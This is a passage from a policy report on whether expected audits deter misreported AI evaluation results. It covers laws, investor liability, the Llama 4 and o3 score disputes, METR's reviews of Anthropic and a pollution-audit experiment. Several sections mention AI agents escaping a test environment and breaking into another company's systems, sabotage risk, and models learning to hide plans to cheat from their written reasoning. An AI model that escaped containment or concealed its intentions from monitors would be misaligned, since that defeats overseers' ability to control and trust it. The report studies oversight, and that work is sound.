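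A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years and records of serious incidents for at least five. An auditor in Europe could therefore reasonably expect to find evaluation records from 2026 still on file in 2035, which no American law guarantees.

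Unlike SB 53, the Act does not specifically ban misleading the public about a model's risks. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a request, or for breaking the developer's other obligations. It has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which would be easier than proving a lie, since an honest but careless mistake might qualify. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

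### The proposed federal law

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill from July 2026 and is not yet law. It would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough and whether it was following its own framework, and would report at least every six months.

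Under the bill, an IVO could see unredacted records and speak to staff. The IVO and the developer would each keep every report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and the government could ask to see all of them. If new information showed that an earlier assessment no longer held, or that a developer's earlier account of its fixes had become inaccurate, the IVO would have seven days to file a new report. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings.

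An IVO would have a reason to be thorough, because it could lose its licence for approving a model with inadequate safeguards. But it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a resulting catastrophe, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing its business.

The bill would forbid a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about the subjects its release report must cover. These include its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Publishing the best of ten runs as though it were typical could well convey a false impression. But it is hard to prove that a developer knew this, and California's law doesn't require such proof.

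The bill differs most from the state laws in its penalty. The penalty is also $1 million per violation, but each day that a violation continues would count separately. If courts decided that a false statement continues until it is corrected, a developer could owe up to $365 million after one year and about $1.1 billion after three. The maximum fine would then rise the longer an audit was delayed, which would partly offset developers' tendency to give less weight to distant penalties. A developer that found its own mistake would also have a reason to correct it promptly.

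The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Even as a draft, it looked unlikely to pass because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. President Trump's December 2025 executive order also threatens the state laws, since it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. A developer writing a system card today therefore can't know which of these laws will still be in force when an auditor reads the card.

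### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review explains that it isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor or require the companies to publish what the auditors find.

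In early December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31.

These auditors will mostly check whether current controls work, and the accord doesn't require them to reopen old system cards. Their audits could still matter indirectly, because a large developer that falsely claimed to have passed one might violate SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

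### Liability to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Selling shares to the public exposes the company to lawsuits that could cost far more than any state fine.

Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, which for most American companies is a Form S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. Something is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sold the shares have a defence if they investigated properly, so they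 have a reason to ask for the evidence behind safety claims. Investors must sue within a year of when they should have discovered the problem, and no more than three years after the offering.

If the S-1 had repeated a false evaluation result and Anthropic's shares fell to $73 because an auditor exposed it, buyers could claim $10 a share under Section 11, or $9.8 billion for the roughly 980 million shares in the offering. But the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so they would have to fall about 15% from that price before buyers could claim any damages.

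Section 11 doesn't cover a false score that appears only in a system card. Investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It bans material misstatements in connection with buying or selling shares, wherever the company makes them. Investors must prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the misstatement caused their losses. They must sue within two years of discovery and five years of the misstatement, so an audit three years after release could still lead to a lawsuit. The rule also covers private share sales, so it applied to Anthropic before it listed and applies to OpenAI now. A public listing adds many more potential plaintiffs and a daily share price for calculating their losses.

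Anthropic's S-1 contains 93 pages of risk factors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another warning, that the company can't guarantee it will correctly identify capabilities it ought to restrict. An investor who had read these warnings would struggle to claim that an honest testing failure was a surprise.

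Warnings like these protect a company much less if it describes something as a possibility when it knows it has already happened. Google discovered in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed users' private data, and its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer would run a similar risk if it warned that its tests *might* miss dangerous abilities when its staff already knew that a test had missed one.

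Investors can only recover losses that a misstatement caused, so securities law probably works best against inflated claims about abilities that bring in revenue. News that a developer had overstated how hard its model is to misuse might barely move the share price. SB 53 works better against false claims about safety than about commercial abilities, and a listed developer in California is subject to both laws.

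The SEC can also impose its own penalties. When these exceed $1 million, it pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to a whistleblower whose information led to the case. That reward may make it easier to persuade an engineer who knows about nine discarded test runs to come forward and tell an auditor where to look.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. It argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's own rules, and vague rules make it easier for a developer to defend itself against such accusations.

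Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches of the law by OpenAI during the year. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to comply with the law, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI had evaluated these models under its Preparedness Framework instead, but the Midas Project objects that this framework does not assess "loss of control", one of the four categories. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

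Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty by early December 2026. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can. It also had to rely on public documents, so it could easily spot a missing section but could not have found a test that OpenAI had run and not reported.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, but apparently on other grounds. The case follows a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims for public nuisance and for breaking the state's Unfair Competition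 Law, a general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, given what the company knew about how its models behaved. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A later auditor would similarly compare a company's past statements with its internal records, although this case concerns the safety of testing, not a misstated score. The suit came only after a major security breach. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI says every major AI lab has the same problem and that it has investigated openly. No court has ruled on the claims.

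The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would match the maximum fine for one breach of SB 53, and courts can count violations of consumer law in the thousands. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for. The Unfair Competition Law allows four years to sue. For now, this older and more general law looks like a bigger threat than SB 53 to a developer that misleads the public.

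### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal, or about $184 million a day. The table shows how long the company would need to take in the amount of each penalty at that rate. The last column gives the largest gain from misreporting that each penalty could offset under the weak audit regime described earlier, in which each dollar of penalty offsets less than 13 cents of gain.

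| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time for Anthropic to earn it | Gain it could offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $128,000 |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $383,000 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 2 days | $47 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1 billion | 5 days | $127 million |
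| Section 11, invented example above | $9.8 billion | 53 days | $1.25 billion |

The EU figure is based on only the first nine months of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, $33.24 billion, so a fine calculated from the full year could be larger. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes.

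If a misstatement is worth $20 million to a developer, as in the earlier example, deterring it under the weak regime would take a sanction of about $157 million. California would have to prove 157 violations and win the maximum fine for each. Even under the strong regime, it would need about 30. The state fines can deter only if they also lead to other losses, such as lost customers or a fall in the share price. Those losses depend on the public learning what the developer did, so a published finding from an Illinois auditor could hurt a developer more than the fine.

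## Have later reviews caught misstated AI evaluations, and did conduct change?

Since 2025, outsiders have caught several AI evaluation claims that misled readers or went beyond the evidence, mostly without legal power to demand records. Some reviewers tested a model once the public could use it, while METR read a developer's unpublished evidence at the developer's invitation. Developers corrected some of the problems these reviewers found. It is much harder to show that any developer reported more accurately because it expected a review.

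### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard of chatbots, which put it second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

But people couldn't download the model that had earned this score. In its announcement, Meta credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and explained in a footnote that it had optimised this version for conversation. Researchers who tried both versions soon noticed that the one on the leaderboard gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable one didn't. LMArena complained that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge the answers. It also added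 the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it was in 32nd place by April 11.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed reports of uneven quality on outside services that were still adjusting their software to run the model. His denial did not address the switch of versions on LMArena, which was enough to explain the fall from 2nd to 32nd. Training on test questions could have inflated other scores, but LMArena has no fixed questions to leak.

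Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the highest score about two standard deviations above their average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. The variants probably differed, though, so Meta could also have used the tests to find out which style voters liked best. LMArena replied that letting one developer submit more models than another isn't unfair.

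In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun had led a separate research group, so he did not witness all of the work directly, and he was not neutral, having left to start his own company. His account goes well beyond what outsiders had established nine months earlier, when they caught one switched version on a leaderboard where anyone could compare the two versions. To confirm the rest, an auditor would need Meta's records of which version produced each score.

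Meta paid no fine. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, a severe sanction for the staff. But Llama 4 had also disappointed many users, so Zuckerberg may have been reacting to a weak model as much as to the flattering numbers. LMArena changed its policies after the episode. No published comparison shows whether Meta's later reports became more accurate.

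### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Other models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch's score of 10%. Epoch used 290 problems, so its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, which would give its score a standard error of about 3.2 points. The gap is roughly four times the standard error of the difference.

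There are several innocent explanations. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, given the model more computing time or tested it on a different problem set. OpenAI had said at the announcement that the 25% came from aggressive use of computing time, and its published results included a lower figure close to Epoch's. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said the public o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and product use.

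OpenAI tested a model and then changed it over the next four months, so its evidence may have supported the December figure. Meta, by contrast, had a higher-scoring version and a released version at the same time, and advertised the higher score. OpenAI would be misreporting if it kept presenting the old score as the new model's.

Outsiders were also suspicious because OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Rerunning the test on the released model can't show whether OpenAI kept that promise, although a much lower score on problems OpenAI had never seen could raise suspicion.

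Epoch couldn't test the model until OpenAI released it, so it published its result two days after the release and four months after the original claim. During those four months, OpenAI kept any benefit the 25% figure brought. Anyone can publicly recheck a result at little expense and without permission, but only after the developer releases the model. A recheck also can't reveal a test that the developer ran but didn't report.

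### METR's first inside reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic start from the developer's unpublished evidence. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR received the unredacted draft, a critique by another team at Anthropic and samples of the test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

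One of these assumptions concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop writing about it, in which case reading its reasoning becomes a poor safety check. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. It later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

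Anthropic's staff may well have believed their first answer, and nothing in METR's account suggests they lied. An outsider's question made them check. Because the report was still a draft, they had no published conclusion to defend and could more easily change their minds. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than the totals suggest. Strictly speaking, this was a check before the report's publication, although Opus 4 had been on sale for months.

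METR was much less able to catch a deliberate lie. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers and compare their accounts, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It might not have caught a developer that gave false but consistent answers.

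In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents, which is evidence a reviewer wouldn't have had before release.

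### The survey in the February 2026 report

The clearest misstatement in these reviews was small. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model scored near the maximum on most relevant tests, so those results could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, and wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

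METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains the background to that sentence. At first, five of the 16 hadn't chosen the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. This much was in the model's system card, but only METR learned, through correspondence with Anthropic, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR's more accurate summary was that 15 people had said no and one hadn't answered.

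One answer matters little, because the survey could not have established much. Its most reassuring option was that the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold within three months. Respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even sixteen clear answers would have left room for a large risk.

The follow-up is more worrying than the miscount because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If two people misread the question and gave alarming answers, and two others misread it and gave reassuring ones, the follow-up would remove the two alarming answers and leave the other mistakes undiscovered. This process can only make the result more reassuring, even if everyone is honest. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five to change their answers, but it had read only summaries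 of the exchanges.

METR began this review on March 6 and sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25. On April 27 it delivered two final versions of the review, one covering the report as published and one assuming Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey. The second version no longer lists the miscount as a problem. Giving Anthropic a milder review for prompt correction is a sensible incentive, as long as the correction follows and the harsher version stays public. METR published both versions and told readers to refer to the original.

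Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. A veto weakens deterrence even if nobody uses it, because a developer that can suppress an auditor's findings has less to fear from them. Anthropic didn't use its veto here and made no redactions. It had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### The August 2026 report

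Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) led to a more important disagreement. The company has a threshold for AI that lets it make two years of research progress in one, and crossing it brings costly security and monitoring commitments. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also said it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative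 than "less than two".

The published statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false on the company's own evidence. The omission still mattered because the estimate of 1.97 was close to the threshold of 2. If Anthropic's uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a figure invented for this example), the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be 46%. If we lower the centre to 1.8 because Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, the chance is still 25%. A reader who saw only the public wording would probably have guessed a much lower chance.

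METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR accepted the main conclusion, as it had with the February report, but objected to how Anthropic had supported or presented it.

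On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This estimate can't show that the August report misstated anything, because it uses data from models and months that Anthropic's authors hadn't yet seen. The private version of the report is much better evidence of a misstatement, since it records what they believed at the time.

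### What Anthropic redacted, and why

For these November reviews, METR had eleven weeks of access from mid-August. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, it withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it couldn't rerun the tests and had to trust the scores in the files.

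METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially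 sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

This is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic didn't use the redactions to hide the unwelcome verdict. But the same information can be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing, and readers can't tell which consideration weighed more. They have to trust METR, which said readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR in turn depends on developers for access. It takes donations, and the companies it evaluates don't pay it, according to KSL, but they give it free use of their models. This dependence could make a reviewer reluctant to upset a developer, although METR published its criticism two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

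In 2025, METR compared the draft of the sabotage report with and without its much smaller redactions and found them justified. This kind of review addresses part of the problem, because someone outside the company has seen what the public can't.

### What changed afterwards

Five days after METR's November reviews, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had previously said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic said it based the new judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

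METR's influence is one possible explanation, but others fit the timing equally well. Progress had continued since August, and McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its own policy. The company was also about to sell shares, and investors can sue over a misleading filing even if the error was honest. If fear of being caught played any part, Anthropic's lawyers may have worried more about investors than about METR.

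The terms of review changed more clearly than the reports did. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review of another section of the August report, conducted under the old terms and based entirely on the report's internal version. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions. Five days before it appeared, Anthropic announced a new arrangement. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can now publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture.

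These terms should strengthen the threat considerably, because an auditor who can search the company's systems depends less on asking the right question, and the developer can no longer count on withholding the answer. But the agreement is voluntary, and it is too early to tell whether Anthropic's reports will improve.

### The missing filters

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters for contractors, which it had found without outside help. The gap lasted longer than any other error described here. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million, or about 400,000 a day.

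METR's reviews would have been unlikely to catch the fault in the filters. In the February report, METR examined only the section on automated research, not the two on chemical and biological weapons. Those two sections would have described only how the filters were supposed to work. Finding the fault required checking whether the filters were running on a particular stream of traffic, which is closer to a security test than a review of a report. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logs, which would have made the fault even harder to find.

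Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic described, but hadn't expected the company to disclose them all publicly. Anthropic knew by then that METR was reading its unredacted reports, so the prospect of outside review might have encouraged it to be candid. It might also have feared a leak or been following its own policy. To tell whether review made a difference, we would need to know what Anthropic would have published without reviewers, and nobody outside the company can observe that.

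### How much the findings cost

The table compares the six problems. For the filters, the time runs from the start of the fault rather than from a published claim.

| Problem | Who found it | How long it took | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4's leaderboard version | Outside researchers and LMArena | Days | Bad press; a sidelined team, according to LeCun |
| o3's FrontierMath score | Epoch AI | 4 months | Bad press |
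| Training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | Anthropic, after METR's question | Before publication | A revised report |
| The missing survey answer | METR, from Anthropic's correspondence | 2 to 3 months | A critical review |
| The understated acceleration | METR, from the private report | Under 3 months | A critical review |
| The missing filters | Anthropic | 11 months | A revised risk rating; bad press |

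None of these is known to have led to a fine. Lost trust is harder to measure, but Anthropic's share offering went ahead two weeks after METR's criticism. That may be because the company had understated its progress, and investors have no obvious reason to object to learning that a company is improving its product twice as fast as a year ago. A finding that Anthropic had exaggerated its models' abilities might have done it much more harm.

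The delays were short compared with the three years in the weak audit regime described earlier. However, the table includes only problems that somebody found and made public, so it omits errors that will take five years to surface and errors that nobody will ever find.

Developers often seem to ignore outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, collected 1,120 findings about leading AI models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It classed 211 as adverse results that might indicate a safety hazard, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

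These figures probably exaggerate how passive developers are. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed the problem in its next model would count as unresponsive. Most of the findings also concern dangerous models rather than misreported results, and a developer might correct an embarrassing number faster than a difficult safety flaw. For deterrence, though, a public response matters more than a quiet fix, because a developer deciding what to publish will look at what happened to others. For 86% of these serious findings, it would see no consequence.

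### Why nobody has measured the deterrent effect

No known study compares how AI developers report their evaluations when they do and don't expect a later audit. The cases above show only that reviewers can detect errors and sometimes get them corrected.

We can't measure how well audits deter misreporting just by comparing developers that invite auditors with developers that don't, because the volunteers are probably more honest to begin with. A developer with more to hide has more reason to refuse an audit. Suppose five careful developers misstate 5% of their reports, five careless ones misstate 25%, and audits have no effect on any of them. If only the careful developers volunteer, the audited group's misstatement rate will be one fifth of the other group's. Someone who didn't know how the groups had formed would conclude that audits prevent 80% of misreporting.

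Public records have the opposite bias. We know about the survey answer and the 1.97 figure because Anthropic let METR see its files. If a developer gave outsiders no access, such errors would not appear in the public record, however many it had made. Anthropic accounts for four of the six rows in the table, which is better evidence of its openness than of how its honesty compares with that of other companies.

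A randomised experiment would solve both problems. Researchers could pick half of the coming year's system cards at random, warn their developers to expect an audit, and then audit all the cards. If the warning cut the share of misstated cards from 20% to 10%, and the auditors caught every misstatement, the study would need about 400 cards to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the auditors caught only 60%, it would need about 710 cards, which would take 14 years at 50 cards a year.

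Measuring the size of exaggerations would be quicker than counting misstatements. Suppose published scores exceed the auditors' reruns by an average of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points between cards, and the warning halves the average. About 126 cards, or two and a half years' worth, would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would still be hard to run cleanly, because the same few teams write most of the cards. A team that had improved its record-keeping for one audited card would probably use the same records for the next. After the first year, every developer would know that cards in the unannounced half are audited too.

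Many risk claims may be too vague for such a comparison. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra would rather see outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence of their own. If a developer says only that a risk is "low", an auditor can rarely show that the claim misstates the evidence, so the developer has little reason to fear an audit. The disagreement over the August report was unusually clear because Anthropic had committed to a number.

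From 2028, Illinois will require audits of every large developer, so dishonest companies won't be able to opt out. That will also leave no unaudited large developers for comparison. Researchers could instead compare the new reports with those from 2026 and 2027, provided that auditors recheck both sets in the same way and developers have kept the older records. But developers have known about the audits since July 2026, so some may already be writing their reports more carefully. If so, the comparison would understate the law's effect.

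## Does an expected audit change what people report in other fields?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on audits in other fields, but nobody has run one on AI developers. They picked some factories, villages or taxpayers at random, warned them to expect an audit or gave them a stricter one, and compared them with the rest. The audits changed behaviour every time, but by very different amounts and not always in the way the auditors wanted. The experiment that most resembles AI evaluations took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the people being checked were themselves testers who reported results.

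### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and send their readings to the state regulator. The regulator can revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

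These safeguards didn't work. Factories shopped around for lenient auditors and paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, when an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) moved a random half of 473 factories to a different audit system for two years and left the rest on the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real work. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the readings, coming unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and sampling the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year,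 auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these "backchecks". The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-measured some factories on the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The old system's auditors reported that 93% of factories met it, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The clustering alone wouldn't have proved that auditors were cheating, because factories might have been cleaning up just enough to pass, but the second measurement ruled that out.

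Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The evidence is weaker for the size of the errors. The new system removed about 70% of the average understatement, but the estimate drops to about 50% in comparisons within the same firms, and the lower estimate could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

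Factories on the new system also polluted less, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Better information probably changed factories' conduct only where the regulator was likely to punish them for polluting. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

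### How much did the backchecks do?

A later auditor of AI evaluations could copy the backchecks by rerunning a random sample of published tests, so it would be useful to know what the backchecks achieved on their own. The experiment didn't measure this, because every factory on the new system got all of the changes together, apart from the bonus pay, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

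The changes also depended on one another. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings if there had been no backchecks. Even with backchecks, a reputation for leniency would have won them customers if they had not been assigned at random.

When the bonuses began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at factories on the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, although anything else that changed for those factories at the start of that year could also explain the rise. But auditors on the new system had been reporting higher pollution since the first season, when nobody had specified a penalty for inaccuracy. They may have expected to lose work if the backchecks showed they were unreliable.

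A more relevant clue comes from the factories on the old system, which nobody backchecked until the end of the second year. Once the checks started, audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked became more accurate at their old-system factories. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors had realised that backchecks could happen there too. They treat the finding as tentative, and it didn't come from random assignment, but it is the part of the study closest to pure deterrence. The factories still chose and paid their auditors, and only the auditors' expectations seem to have changed.

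### Road projects in Indonesia

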